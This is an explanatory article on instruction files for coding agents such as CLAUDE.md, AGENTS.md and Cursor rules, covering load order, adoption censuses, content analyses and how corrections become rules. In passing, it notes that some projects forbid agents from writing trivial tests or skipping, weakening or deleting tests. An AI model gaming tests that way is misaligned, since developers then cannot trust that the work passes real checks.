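# Agent-edited instruction files in software repositories: CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and Cursor rules

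## What is an instruction file, and how does a coding agent read it?

An instruction file is a text file in a software project that a coding agent loads as standing guidance. A coding agent is a program built on a language model that reads, edits and runs code with some autonomy. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The most common instruction files are named CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md. They hold information such as which command runs the tests or which folder nobody should edit by hand. Both people and agents write these files, often just after someone has corrected an agent's mistake. Agents then load whatever was added in later sessions, including sessions that use newer models that might never have made the mistake.

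Coding agents need instruction files because ordinary use does not change a language model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output. Beyond its training, a model can use only the text in its context window, and according to Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, each session begins with a fresh one. A developer who tells the agent on Monday which package manager the project uses will have to repeat it on Tuesday, unless it is saved somewhere the agent will load it from. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, compares agents with human contributors, who learn a project's norms as others review their work. An agent often starts a task without that history.

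A repository is a project's folder of files together with the record of changes to them. A commit is one recorded change, with an author, a date and a message. A pull request is a proposal to merge one or more commits into the project's main copy, and other people can review the proposal before anyone accepts it. A co-author line at the end of a commit message credits someone besides the author, and some coding agents add one in their own name. A project's instruction files are normally in the repository, so everyone who copies the project gets them, and every committed edit is recorded with its date. Researchers can therefore count the files and follow them over time, at least on GitHub, which hosts most of the public repositories in these studies.

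Here is an invented CLAUDE.md for a small Python project:

```
# Tide tables
This service predicts harbour tides; the mobile app lives in another repository.
- Install dependencies with `uv sync`, never with `pip install`.
- Run `make check` and get a clean result before calling a task finished.
- Do not edit anything under `generated/`; change `schema.yaml` and run `make schema`.
- Store all times in UTC.
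<!-- Added after the March clock change shifted every forecast by an hour. -->
@docs/releasing.md
```

The heading names the project, and the sentence under it gives the scope so that the agent does not go looking for the app's code. The `uv sync` line is needed because much published Python advice uses `pip install`, and a model will probably do the same unless something in its context indicates otherwise. The `make check` line sets a condition for finishing. The `generated/` line prohibits hand edits, which a script would overwrite the next time it ran, and gives the right way to get the same result. The UTC line states a convention that an agent might not infer from the code. The remark about March is a comment for the file's maintainers. Claude Code strips such comments before the text enters the model's context, but an agent that opens the file directly does see them. The last line imports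 the release guide, so Claude Code loads its contents along with the rest.

### The formats and their history

The oldest format in this group is Cursor's `.cursorrules`, a single free-form file. Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues (2026) collected 12,110 of these files in *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects*. The earliest dates from May 2023 and has not been edited since. The next is from April 2024, and the numbers began rising sharply only in the middle of that year. The example they print opens with "You are an expert in TypeScript, Node.js, React, and Tailwind" and then gives naming and style preferences.

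Cursor soon replaced the single file with a directory, `.cursor/rules`, introduced in version 0.45. A project can keep several rules there in separate files, and the agent chooses which to follow. Dean Rie (2025) pointed a user of Cursor's forum to the feature on 28 January 2025. The next release, which Cursor's *Agent is ready and UI refresh* (2025) dates to 19 February, let a project apply such a rule globally, which probably removed the main reason for keeping the old file. Cursor made `.cursorrules` a legacy format that same month, according to Sun and colleagues, though in September 2025 it still listed the format as supported but deprecated.

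Anthropic released Claude Code, which reads CLAUDE.md, in February 2025. *Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex adopted AGENTS.md in May 2025 and that a public specification followed in August. AGENTS.md is written in plain Markdown (text with light marks for headings and lists) and is not tied to one tool. GitHub Copilot uses `copilot-instructions.md`, and Google's Gemini uses GEMINI.md.

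For more than a year Claude Code did not read AGENTS.md directly, so some projects worked around this with a CLAUDE.md that did little more than refer the agent to AGENTS.md. Galster and colleagues found 311 such files in a snapshot they took in February 2026, in which repositories with both files had typically gained CLAUDE.md first. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed AGENTS.md support in Claude Code's changelog, under version 2.1.277. Five days later the company extended it to sessions that run through Amazon Bedrock and other cloud services, and to sessions with telemetry off. Cursor was already reading CLAUDE.md in the same way as AGENTS.md by August 2026.

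### What Claude Code loads, and in what order

Suppose a developer starts Claude Code in the directory `shop/api/`. According to Anthropic, the program then gathers instruction files from the broadest scope to the narrowest:

1. The organisation's file comes first. An administrator can install one CLAUDE.md for all users of a machine (on Linux, at `/etc/claude-code/CLAUDE.md`). Developers can exclude other CLAUDE.md files through a setting, but not this one.
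2. The user's own file, `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md`, follows. It holds one person's preferences for every project on that machine.
3. Next come the project files. Claude Code takes the CLAUDE.md in the working directory and in every directory above it, and orders them from the top of the file system downwards, so that `shop/CLAUDE.md` stands before `shop/api/CLAUDE.md`.
4. Within each of those directories a CLAUDE.local.md, if there is one, goes directly after the CLAUDE.md. It is for private notes on the project, and the developer tells git to ignore it so that colleagues never receive it.

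Claude Code joins all of this into one text, with the narrowest instructions last. Later instructions do not override earlier ones, and if two conflict, Claude may follow either. At the start of each session, Claude Code also loads an index of auto memory, the notes that Claude keeps for itself on the user's machine.

Some instructions load only when the agent works on the files they cover. A CLAUDE.md in a subdirectory such as `shop/api/payments/` loads only once Claude reads, writes or edits another file in that directory. A project can also keep rules on separate topics in `.claude/rules/`. Rule files without a `paths` field load at launch, while one with the pattern `src/**/*.tsx` loads when Claude works on a matching file. This saves space in the context window, but if an agent never opens a file in `payments/`, the guidance for that directory doesn't load, even if the agent's work elsewhere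 affects payments.

When Claude Code compacts a long conversation to free up room, it reloads the project's root CLAUDE.md from disk. It reloads CLAUDE.md files in subdirectories and path-specific rules only when it next works with a file they cover. Instructions that the developer gave only in the chat may be lost.

By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md in the working directory or any directory above it. The user's and the organisation's CLAUDE.md files do not count for this check. If a developer adds a private CLAUDE.local.md to a project that relies on AGENTS.md, Claude stops reading the shared file in that developer's sessions only, and the developer may not notice. A setting makes Claude Code read both, or a project can keep a CLAUDE.md that imports the other file with the line `@AGENTS.md`.

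In Cursor, the author of each rule decides when it applies. Cursor's documentation page, *Rules*, describes four types. A rule can apply to every chat session, to files that match a pattern, when the agent judges it relevant from a short description, or when the developer mentions it by name. Fields at the top of the rule's file set its type. The file must end in `.mdc`, and Cursor ignores plain `.md` files in the same directory. Claude Code's path-specific rules, by contrast, depend only on which files the agent touches. Its nearest equivalent to Cursor's description-based rules is the skill, which Claude can load when it judges one relevant. The two products also handle conflicts differently. Cursor merges team, project and user rules in that order and gives precedence to the earlier source. But the merged rules still reach the model as text, so the model presumably has to apply that precedence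 itself.

### Guidance and enforcement

Claude Code delivers the contents of CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt, which is the text the software uses to set up the model. Claude reads the message and tries to follow it, but Anthropic states that strict compliance is not guaranteed, "especially for vague or conflicting instructions". The same is true of the organisation's file, although it is harder to exclude.

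The `generated/` line in the tide-table example is therefore a request. A team that needs this rule enforced can deny the action in Claude Code's permission settings, which the client program applies regardless of what the model decides. It can also write a hook, a command that the software runs at a fixed point in the agent's work; a hook that runs before the agent uses a tool can block the action. A hook can also run the `make check` checks before every commit, without depending on the model to follow the instruction. An instruction like "keep functions small and readable" is harder to enforce with a hook because it is hard to express as a command.

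Cursor's term "enforce" can be misleading. When a team's administrators enforce a rule, members can no longer turn it off, but the model still receives the same kind of text. Cursor's documentation also says that AI guidance should not be a team's only security control. With a permission setting, a team knows in advance what will happen when the agent tries a forbidden edit, whereas it has to test how often the agent follows a written rule and whether the rule improves the work.

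### How many projects have one

The broadest recent count of popular projects is Zarzycki's census of October 2026, which covered 22,854 active GitHub repositories with at least 1,000 stars (a star is a user's bookmark). Of these, 6,006 (26.3%) had an AGENTS.md or a CLAUDE.md in their top directory. The share rose with popularity, from 23.2% in the lowest tier to 59.6% in the highest, though the highest tier is small and the figure represents only 53 of its 89 repositories. These files were also more common in TypeScript projects (40.8%) than in C projects (13.0%). Counting the other formats on Zarzycki's list raises the overall share only to 29.1%.

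Other counts are lower. Galster and colleagues found configuration files for coding agents in 2,923 of 32,564 repositories in February 2026, about 9%. Cardoen, Mens and Decan, in *GHAgentFiles*, found instruction, skill or subagent files in the histories of 27,717 of 165,281 repositories up to 1 July 2026, about 17%. The three percentages come from different populations as well as different dates, so they don't form a growth curve. Galster and colleagues included only projects from before 2024 with at least two contributors, while Cardoen and colleagues required 300 commits but did not require stars. Cardoen and colleagues did find growth, with agent files emerging from early 2025 and instruction files rising more steeply from December of that year.

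Projects now usually start with AGENTS.md. In Zarzycki's census, 2,566 repositories had only AGENTS.md, 1,052 had only CLAUDE.md, and 2,388 had both. Where both existed, CLAUDE.md pointed to AGENTS.md in 1,540 repositories and AGENTS.md pointed to CLAUDE.md in 182; only 598 kept separate content in each file. Among projects that adopted instruction files between January and August 2025, 73.7% began with CLAUDE.md. Among those that adopted them since May 2026, the share is 17.1%. Some projects that appear to have started with AGENTS.md had only renamed an older file, but Zarzycki puts these at 3.8% of the cases, too few to matter. Much of the shift came while Claude Code, one of the most widely used agents, still needed a pointer to find AGENTS.md.

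The lead is less clear when counting files instead of repositories. In Cardoen and colleagues' data, Claude's formats made up 36.7% of instruction files in July 2026 and AGENTS.md made up 35.1%. However, their Claude group counts each file in `.claude/rules/` separately, so one project can contribute many files.

A file's presence also does not prove that anyone uses it. Galster and colleagues searched the commit histories of 2,895 repositories with configuration files and found commits by AI agents in 71.8% of them. The other repositories may contain abandoned files, or commits by agents that leave no signature. Popular projects are not typical of everyone who writes these files. Sun and colleagues searched GitHub for `.cursorrules` without a popularity filter, and 68.5% of the repositories they found had a single maintainer.

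## What do the files contain?

Instruction files in popular projects consist mostly of rules, with some project description and a fair number of commands and pointers to other documents. The most detailed evidence is Zarzycki's census of October 2026, which classifies the files statement by statement. Other studies rank the statements' subjects differently, but they looked at different projects. In the census, a human reader and the models that sorted the statements also agreed least about subject.

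### How the census classified the text

Zarzycki selected GitHub repositories that had at least 1,000 stars and were active, meaning they had received new work in the 90 days before 16 October 2026. The main programming language had to be one of thirteen, and the search excluded archived projects and forks (copies of other projects). Zarzycki did not select projects based on whether they used coding agents. The AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md in a repository's top directory were treated as one instruction set, so a CLAUDE.md that only points to AGENTS.md did not count as a second text.

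Lines are a poor unit for counting rules, because one rule can run over several lines and one line can hold several rules. Zarzycki therefore had Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of three Anthropic models in the study, divide the files by meaning into 341,852 statements, each with one claim or one instruction. In 99.4% of cases, the passage it returned appears word for word in the file, so the model was almost always copying text rather than inventing it, though it may still have divided the text in the wrong places.

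Models also drafted the categories. Sonnet 5.5 proposed codes from 350 documents, and Opus 5.5 merged them into a codebook whose categories include what a statement does, how binding it is and whether it gives a reason. Opus proposed a separate list of 57 subjects in ten areas. Haiku then coded the whole corpus, and Sonnet coded a sample of 1,198 files. Most of the percentages below come from the 992 repositories whose files Sonnet coded completely. Zarzycki drew the sample by file, so repositories had unequal chances of being included. Zarzycki corrected for this by weighting each repository by the inverse of its chance, so one with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten.

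On 43 files that all three models coded, Sonnet and Opus agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.76 and 0.89 depending on the dimension. (Kappa is 0 when two coders agree only as often as expected by chance, and 1 when they always agree.) Haiku's agreement with Sonnet ranged from 0.47 to 0.81.

Agreement with a person was lower. Zarzycki drew 100 statements to code before seeing the models' answers, but stopped after 60 because the work took longer than planned. Zarzycki accepted the boundaries of 92% of the statements and the models' restatements of 93%, but agreed less often with how the models classified them. Excluding references, Zarzycki and the models agreed on whether a statement was a description or a rule in 82–83% of cases, on its subject area in only 43–50%, and on its specific subject in 32–37%.

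Some of this text is hard for anyone to classify. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) reprints a line from the AGENTS.md of a project called Compass: "`yarn test:core` - Takes ~2 seconds. NEVER CANCEL. Always tests pass." The line names a command, describes its behavior and forbids cancelling it. Zarzycki tended to classify a list of commands with comments as rules and rarely used the label "reference".

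The low agreement on subjects makes every census figure about what the rules concern less certain, including the order of the subject areas. It also affects the detailed counts of what rules on pull requests and commit messages require, since those use Haiku's uncorrected codes. The split between rules, descriptions and references is uncertain too, mainly over which statements count as references. Word counts are mechanical, so none of this affects them. Zarzycki's blind reading did not cover whether a statement gives a reason or cites an incident, so those two figures come from the models alone. The check is also rough, because it used one reviewer and 60 statements. With a sample that size, 30 matches would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 38% to 62%.

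### What the rules concern and how they are worded

The median instruction set has 818 words. One in ten has 163 words or fewer, and one in ten has more than 3,000. On average, 52.6% of a repository's statements are rules, 29.8% are descriptions and 17.6% are references, such as commands and pointers to other documents. Almost every instruction set (98.2%) has at least one rule.

According to the models' labels, 74.4% of repositories have a rule on code conventions and quality, 72.6% on building, environment and delivery, and 67.3% on how the agent should work and behave. The first two figures would be too close to rank even if the labels were reliable. Fewer repositories have rules on documentation (61.7%), testing (60.2%), and version control and collaboration (58.0%). Although 86.2% of instruction sets include knowledge of the project itself, many only describe it, and just 54.3% have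 a rule about it.

Projects share these broad areas more than they share particular rules. The most common specific subject is checking the work before declaring it done, which appears as a rule in 49.7% of repositories. Rules about writing tests appear in 48.2%, and rules about the instruction files themselves in 44.3%.

Projects' rules often name a concrete requirement. Among files with rules on pull-request descriptions, 27.2% require a test plan or other evidence that the change works, and 23.3% require a link to the issue it addresses. Among those with rules on commit messages, 36.7% require Conventional Commits, a format in which each message opens with a type such as `feat:` or `fix:`. Among those with rules on tests, 8.1% prohibit trivial tests, and 4.9% prohibit skipping, weakening or deleting tests. These prohibitions are presumably there because of agents.

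There is no common practice on whether to credit the AI. Rules on commit messages more often forbid attribution to an AI (7.5% of repositories with such rules) than require it (59 repositories). Rules on pull request descriptions more often require disclosure (5.8% of repositories with such rules) than prohibit it (1.9%). The commit and pull request figures come from mostly different repositories.

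Most instruction sets mark at least one rule as mandatory (80.9%) and prohibit at least one thing (77.8%). Within a file, though, both are a minority. Prohibitions make up 15.8% of an average repository's directives, Zarzycki's term for any statement with binding force, from an obligation to a permission. The most common form is a plain imperative. Three rules that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues reprint show the range:

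- A developer's personal website has a plain imperative tied to a moment in the work: "Before pushing: run `just fmt`, `just mypy`, and `just test`".
- Compass has a prohibition for people and agents writing interface tests: "Do NOT use `data-` attributes or CSS selectors to locate elements." The next sentence gives the alternative.
- LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, tells the agent to "Always attempt to preserve function signatures, argument positions, and names" for public methods. The emphasis is strong, but "attempt" leaves room for exceptions.

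None of the three gives its reason in the sentence itself, which is typical. In the census, 74.0% of directives carry no reason, although 82.9% of repositories give a reason somewhere. Only 10.8% of repositories cite an incident or other evidence for any of their rules, so the comment about the March clock change in the tide-table example is unusual. A reason may exist in a commit message or pull-request discussion, which the census did not check. But someone reading only the file can't tell whether an unexplained rule was written because of a real failure or a passing preference, which makes it harder to judge later whether the rule is safe to delete.

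Vague directives appear in 40.5% of repositories but make up only 3.5% of all directives. Most rules apply to any agent, and only 8.6% of repositories have rules that name a particular one.

Content varies with the kind of project, though these comparisons use Haiku's uncorrected codes. Projects in compiled languages, which need a build step before the code can run, had 1.68 times the odds of giving build or run instructions. More popular projects more often had rules on pull requests or AI contributions. In exploratory tests, projects with more commits in the past year more often covered version control and less often covered project knowledge. In repositories with separate content in CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md was more descriptive by 6.3 percentage points.

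### Repositories already tied to agents

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues instead started with AIDev, a dataset of repositories to which coding agents had contributed, and kept the repositories with at least five stars. They collected 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 repositories: 922 named CLAUDE.md, 694 named AGENTS.md and 687 named `copilot-instructions.md`. These projects are much smaller than those in the census. Half of the repositories with a CLAUDE.md had 51 stars or fewer.

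The researchers measured length and structure in all the files, but the content figures come from 332 that two people read and labelled using 16 types of instruction. A file could have several labels. The two readers agreed on 80.3% of the labels, and a third person settled the rest. The most common type was testing, in 75.9% of files, followed by implementation details such as code style (70.8%), architecture (68.1%), the development process (65.1%) and how to build and run the program (63.0%). Security appeared in 14.8% and performance in 14.5%. A single line on a subject was enough to count, so the percentages don't show how much detail the files contain on each subject.

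Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues conclude that developers give agents few guardrails on the quality of their code, based on the low figures for security and performance. But they caution that a team may handle security through code review or automatic scanners and see no need to write security instructions for the agent.

Zarzycki applied the same 16 types to the census files, using Haiku to assign them. Haiku assigned too many labels compared with the human readers, so Zarzycki corrected the shares with a formula from epidemiology:

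```
corrected share = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)
```

Here *q* is the share of files that the model labels with a type, *Se* is the share of true cases it finds, and *Sp* is the share of other files it correctly leaves unlabelled. Suppose a model labels 40% of files as covering security, finding every file that does but also wrongly labelling 20% of those that don't. The corrected share is (0.40 + 0.80 − 1) / (1 + 0.80 − 1), or 25%. Zarzycki estimated *Se* and *Sp* from 324 files that readers in the earlier study had labelled. The table compares some of the results. Its figures for agent-using repositories leave out Copilot's files, so they differ slightly from those above.

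| Type of instruction | Agent-using repositories, coded by people | Census, coded by Haiku and corrected (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI integration (the agent's role and behaviour) | 22% | 71% (59–92) |
| Documentation and references | 29% | 72% (62–85) |
| Development process | 68% | 91% (82–100) |
| Security | 17% | 28% (22–33) |
| Architecture | 71% | 70% (63–75) |
| Testing | 83% | 67% (51–75) |
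| Build and run | 71% | 49% (27–61) |

In this comparison, the sample of repositories tied to agents has more files about testing and building and far fewer about how the agent should behave. The last difference may be surprising. Agent use is probably not the cause, because within the census, projects with a higher share of commits marked as an agent's work had slightly fewer rules on agent behaviour. Popularity could explain part of the gap in coverage of the development process, because the more popular census projects more often had rules on pull requests. The census is also newer, and projects may have learned over time to write more about agent behaviour. Neither study can separate these explanations.

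Labelling errors may explain some of the gap. The correction assumes that Haiku makes the same kinds of error on the census files as on the older ones, and AI integration is hard for models to recognise. When Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues had GPT-5 label their files, only a third of those it assigned to this type belonged there. The apparent shortage of build instructions is also doubtful, because 87.6% of repositories have some statement on building, environment or delivery under the census's own, broader subject list.

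The census files are longer as well. The median instruction set in the census has 818 words, while the medians in the earlier sample were 485 for CLAUDE.md, 535 for Copilot's files and 335.5 for AGENTS.md. Combining two files into one set explains little of the difference, because only about a tenth of the repositories keep separate content in both.

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues also found the files hard to read by the Flesch reading-ease score, which falls as sentences and words get longer. CLAUDE.md files had a median score of 42, in the "difficult" band. But the scores correlated only weakly (0.19) with one person's ratings of 100 files. Files that scored as easy were mostly flat lists of short commands, while those that scored as hard often had the fullest descriptions of the architecture, which an agent may need.

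### Cursor rules

The two studies of Cursor rules cover projects at opposite ends of the size range. Sun and colleagues collected `.cursorrules` files mainly from small projects. The median repository had 29 commits, and web technologies made up just over half of the languages in use. The files are short, with a median of 3.26 kilobytes, or perhaps 500 words. The researchers randomly selected 65 files for close reading, 51 in the old format and 14 in the newer `.mdc` format. One person did most of the coding. A second person independently coded five of the same files, and the two then merged overlapping codes. On five further files, their agreement reached 0.897 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement.

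The Cursor rules studied mostly concerned code quality and engineering practice, project structure and configuration, and maintainability. Security came up less often. The same themes appeared in both the older and newer formats, so Cursor's move to separate rule files does not seem to have changed what people wrote, although 14 newer files is a small sample.

In *Beyond the Prompt*, Jiang and Nam (2025) studied 401 repositories with `.mdc` rules. These projects were larger and more often collaborative, with almost three-quarters under an organisation's account. The two researchers coded every line of text in 30 repositories, with a kappa of 0.71 between them. They then had a Gemini model label all the repositories three times and kept the majority label for each line. The model's agreement with the two researchers on the original 30 repositories was 0.64 and 0.65.

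The researchers sorted the lines into five themes: project information, conventions, guidelines, examples and directives to the model. Much of this could come from documentation written for people. Many of the conventions name an existing style guide, such as PEP 8 for Python. Project information includes the languages and libraries in use, the purpose of each directory and recent changes, as in "No need for 'postcss-import' or 'autoprefixer' anymore". A line like that can stop an agent from using something the project has dropped, since the code alone often doesn't make clear that it was dropped.

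Only the directives to the model have no counterpart in documentation for people. Sun and colleagues' example opens with "You are an expert in TypeScript", which is probably one of these directives. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues counted similar role descriptions under AI integration. Jiang and Nam warn that they studied fairly early adopters, who may still have been experimenting with what to write.

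### Configuration smells

Programmers call a feature of code a "smell" when it often indicates a deeper problem without being an error in itself. In *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to instruction files. They read the first 30 results of a Google search for good and bad practice, kept 14 articles and documentation pages, and grouped the warnings in them into six smells. They then looked for these smells in 100 files (39 AGENTS.md and 61 CLAUDE.md) from the most-starred applications they could find in January 2026.

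| Smell | Definition | Files flagged (of 100) | Confirmed by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lint leakage | The file repeats rules that linters, formatters or similar tools already check | 62 | 58 |
| Context bloat | The file is too long; in practice, 200 lines or more | 42 | not applicable |
| Skill leakage | Instructions for rare or specialised tasks load in every session, though they belong in a skill | 35 | 29 |
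| Conflicting instructions | Two instructions contradict each other | 28 | 16 |
| Init fossilization | Nobody has revised a file that an agent generated; in practice, the file has a single commit | 24 | not applicable |
| Blind reference | The file points to another document without explaining what it is for | 16 | 14 |

Only nine files had none of the six smells. A Gemini model flagged cases of four of the smells and the first author checked each one, which is why the last two columns differ. The model was least reliable on conflicts, where 12 of its 28 findings were wrong.

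A linter is a program that checks code for style faults and likely errors. Lint leakage is the clearest case of text that a project could move out of the instruction file. The AGENTS.md of Google's `adk-python`, a toolkit for building agents, had a style guide that set the indentation, a maximum line length of 80 characters and the capitalisation of names. A tool can check all of these every time without using any of the context window. The maintainers later moved the section into a skill. The 58% probably overstates true duplication, because the model's prompt contained the instruction file but not the project's linter settings. The model could therefore detect rules that linters usually check, but not whether that project's linter checked them.

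Skill leakage is similar, except that the text does need to exist somewhere. Quickemu, a tool for running virtual machines, had a five-step procedure in its AGENTS.md for adding support for a new operating system. An agent fixing an unrelated bug would load it too. Testing procedures were the most common leak, making up 10 of the 29 confirmed cases.

Even a small conflict can leave the agent with no correct choice. The instruction file for the component library Inkline had one section with an instruction to put components in `packages/ui/components` and another with an instruction to create them in `packages/components`. Conflicts were much more common in long files. Of the files with a confirmed conflict, 81% also had context bloat, compared with 42% of all the files.

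The single-commit test for init fossilization is the loosest of the detection methods. It does not check whether an agent generated the file, so it would also count a short file that someone wrote by hand and got right the first time. However, dos Santos and colleagues showed that the projects were not dormant, since all 24 had commits after the file appeared and two had more than 1,500.

The catalogue collects advice from 14 sources. Six came from well-known companies, including Anthropic and GitHub, and the 200-line limit is Anthropic's recommendation. Dos Santos and colleagues did not test whether removing a smell makes an agent work better. Developers rarely discuss such problems publicly. Among 383 pull requests that changed these files, the researchers found relevant discussion in 17, and only two of those dealt with a problem in the file's configuration. In one of the two, the maintainers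 cut their AGENTS.md from 598 lines to 149.

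## How does an agent's mistake become a written rule?

A mistake becomes a rule when someone decides that a correction should outlast the current session. Someone then has to write the rule, choose a file for it and merge it into the project's main branch. An agent can do most of this work, often after a single request from the developer.

Public repositories rarely preserve every step from mistake to rule, because the correction usually happens in a private chat and few instruction files mention the incident behind a rule. The example below is therefore invented. It uses the earlier tide-table project to show how the line about UTC, with its comment about March, could have ended up in CLAUDE.md.

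### One edit from start to finish

When British clocks go forward on 29 March 2026, the service's forecasts are an hour out. The developer asks Claude Code to find the cause. Claude traces the error to a function it wrote in an earlier session, which saves each tide in local time without noting the time zone. It changes the function to save UTC, the reference time that ignores summer time, and adds a test for the date of a clock change. This corrects the forecasts, but an agent could make the same mistake in the next function it writes, which the new test would not cover.

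So the developer types "add this to CLAUDE.md". Claude drafts one line:

```
- IMPORTANT: Never call `datetime.now()` in `forecast.py`. This broke the forecasts on 29 March.
```

The draft is accurate but too narrow. It prohibits one call in one file, which Claude has already fixed, and gives no alternative. An agent could obey it and still save local time somewhere else. "Be careful with time zones" would be too vague, because nobody could check whether an agent had complied. Anthropic recommends instructions concrete enough to verify, such as "Run `npm test` before committing" instead of "Test your changes". The developer asks for a rule about the cause, so Claude shortens the line to "Store all times in UTC" and moves the history into a comment for later maintainers.

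The new rule also has to fit the rules already in the file. If CLAUDE.md had a line reading "Use local time everywhere", adding the UTC rule below it would create a conflict, and the agent should replace the old line. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a system that turns users' corrections into lasting rules, and tests this step on 16 real corrections from three users. Some restated an existing rule, some narrowed or replaced one, and others were new. The system chose the right kind of update in 15 cases, and in 13 of those it also identified the right existing rule. Most errors occurred when several existing rules were closely related. Accuracy stayed about the same when the collection grew from 2 rules to 497, though with 16 cases, each case changes accuracy by about six percentage points.

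The next step is to choose a file for the rule. The UTC rule applies to everyone on the project and to any code that handles time, so it belongs in the CLAUDE.md at the top of the repository. If only the forecasting code handled times, a path-specific rule would keep the line out of sessions that never touch that code. A personal preference, such as how long Claude's explanations should be, would belong in the developer's own file.

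A project that also has an AGENTS.md needs more care. In 872 of the repositories in Zarzycki's census, CLAUDE.md imports AGENTS.md. If a developer asks Claude to add a rule to CLAUDE.md in such a project and Claude follows the request literally, the rule goes below the import, where Claude will load it but an agent that reads only AGENTS.md will not. In another 629 repositories, CLAUDE.md is a symbolic link to AGENTS.md. Claude Code's editing tools do not write through such a link and direct Claude to edit AGENTS.md instead, so the rule also reaches other agents that read that file.

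The tide-table project has only a CLAUDE.md, and the developer's settings make Claude Code ask before it edits a file. It shows the change and waits for an answer:

```
 - Do not edit anything under `generated/`; change `schema.yaml` and run `make schema`.
+- Store all times in UTC.
+<!-- Added after the March clock change shifted every forecast by an hour. -->
 @docs/releasing.md
```

Accepting the edit changes only the developer's own copy of the repository. Claude commits the repaired function, the test and the rule together, adds a co-author line in its own name, and opens a pull request. A colleague who was not in the chat can now question the rule. If the developer worked alone and committed straight to the main copy, nobody else would read the rule before it took effect. Because the rule and the repair are in one commit, anyone who later looks up the rule's history will also find the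 faulty code.

After the colleague merges the pull request, other developers receive the rule when they update their copies of the repository. Their next Claude Code sessions load it at launch. A developer can confirm that CLAUDE.md loaded by running `/context all`, which lists the instruction files in the session.

### Which mistakes lead to rules

Anthropic and Cursor advise against writing a rule after every error. Anthropic suggests adding to CLAUDE.md when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, or when the developer types a correction they also typed last session. It suggests the same when a code review catches something Claude should have known, or when a new teammate would need the same information. Cursor recommends starting with few rules and adding more only when the agent repeats a mistake. The tide error had happened once, so it would not meet Cursor's standard, but it would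 meet Anthropic's because a new teammate would also need to know that the service stores UTC.

A failed test is usually a weaker reason to write a rule than a person's correction. The agent sees the failure, fixes the code and reruns the test, which will catch the same error if it recurs. A written rule would prevent some failed attempts, but a reviewer's comment often contains information that no automated check covers.

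*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) describes a procedure for turning review comments into rules. The agent writes code and goes through a checklist before presenting it to a human reviewer. Each accepted comment that points to a general class of mistake leads to a new rule, while a comment on a one-off typo does not. The sample rule, R17, was written after a reviewer noticed that a new internal HTTP client was missing from an allowlist. The list is part of a defence against server-side request forgery, in which an outsider makes a server send requests on their behalf. R17 requires the agent to add every new internal client to the list. The entry also records the rule's scope, reason and date (28 February 2026), the comment that prompted it, and the checklist item that now covers the mistake.

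Few rules in public files have such a record. A maintainer who wonders about R17 after a change of security policy can use it to find the original comment. The paper also describes the procedure as a ratchet, in which the set of mistakes the agent can detect in its own work only grows. The list of rules certainly grows, but the agent would also have to keep following the old rules as new ones are added, and Anthropic warns that longer files reduce adherence.

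It is hard to say how many rules begin with an agent's mistake, because developers' survey answers differ from their commits. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) studied both in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, which covers code editors built around AI, such as Cursor and Amazon's Kiro. They sent survey invitations to people who had committed changes to rule files between June 2025 and January 2026. Of the 2,140 that arrived, 99 (under 5%) led to a valid response. Forty-three respondents were in China, and only ten named Claude Code among their tools.

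When asked why they modify rule files, 77.8% of the respondents chose correcting the AI's errors and 63.6% chose refining the wording or strategy. They could choose several answers. When asked how they create rules, 71.7% said they have an AI generate them and then refine the result, and 48.5% said they add rules only when the AI makes a mistake. It therefore seems common, at least among the respondents, for a person to edit an agent's draft, as in the tide-table example.

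Corrections look rare in the repositories. Cai and colleagues extracted 1,540 changes to individual rules and could assign a reason to 504 of them. Of those 504, 32 (6.3%) were corrections, 147 extended the guidance to new parts of a project or new features of the editor, and 134 supplied background about the project.

Both results can be true, because a respondent who changed one rule in twenty because of an error can still choose that answer, whereas the repository figure is a share of all explained changes. The method for assigning reasons probably also missed many corrections. Three language models had to agree that the reason was clear, either because the commit message described the change or because the rule matched a file that changed in the same commit. A rule about a new folder passes this test more easily than a rule that someone adds after correcting the agent, under the message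 "update rules". The projects were also small, and about half had a single contributor, who has little reason to explain changes.

The survey did not ask what form corrections took, although the study's abstract also says that surveyed developers typically correct errors by adding new prohibitions, and later work repeats this as a survey result. The claim comes from the 32 corrections in the repositories, of which 22 added a rule, seven edited one and three deleted one. These counts suggest that developers add rules more often than they edit them. They are weak evidence about prohibitions, because the researchers' coding guide counted a change as a correction if it introduced a prohibition.

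### Where Claude Code saves a lesson

If a developer tells Claude Code to "add this to CLAUDE.md", it edits the project's file, which colleagues can see. If the developer asks it to "remember" something instead, it saves that in auto memory on the developer's own machine, where colleagues won't see it.

A project often has a CLAUDE.md before anyone has corrected anything, because the `/init` command drafts one. Claude examines the code and writes down the build commands, test instructions and conventions. It also includes relevant parts of existing Cursor and Copilot instructions. If a CLAUDE.md already exists, `/init` suggests improvements instead of overwriting it. An optional interactive version also offers to set up skills and hooks, asks follow-up questions and presents a proposal before it writes any files.

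The draft that `/init` produces can include only what Claude finds in the repository, so Anthropic tells users to add instructions that Claude would not discover on its own. Corrections are a good source of these. The draft can also record a mistake as a convention. If the tide-table developer had run `/init` in early March, Claude would have found code that saved local times and could have written this down as the project's practice.

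Auto memory needs no request at all. It is on by default in local sessions, and Claude decides as it works whether something would be useful in a later conversation. It saves four kinds of note:

- **User** notes describe the developer's role, expertise and working preferences.
- **Feedback** notes hold corrections, along with approaches that the developer has confirmed. The UTC correction would probably go here if nobody mentioned CLAUDE.md.
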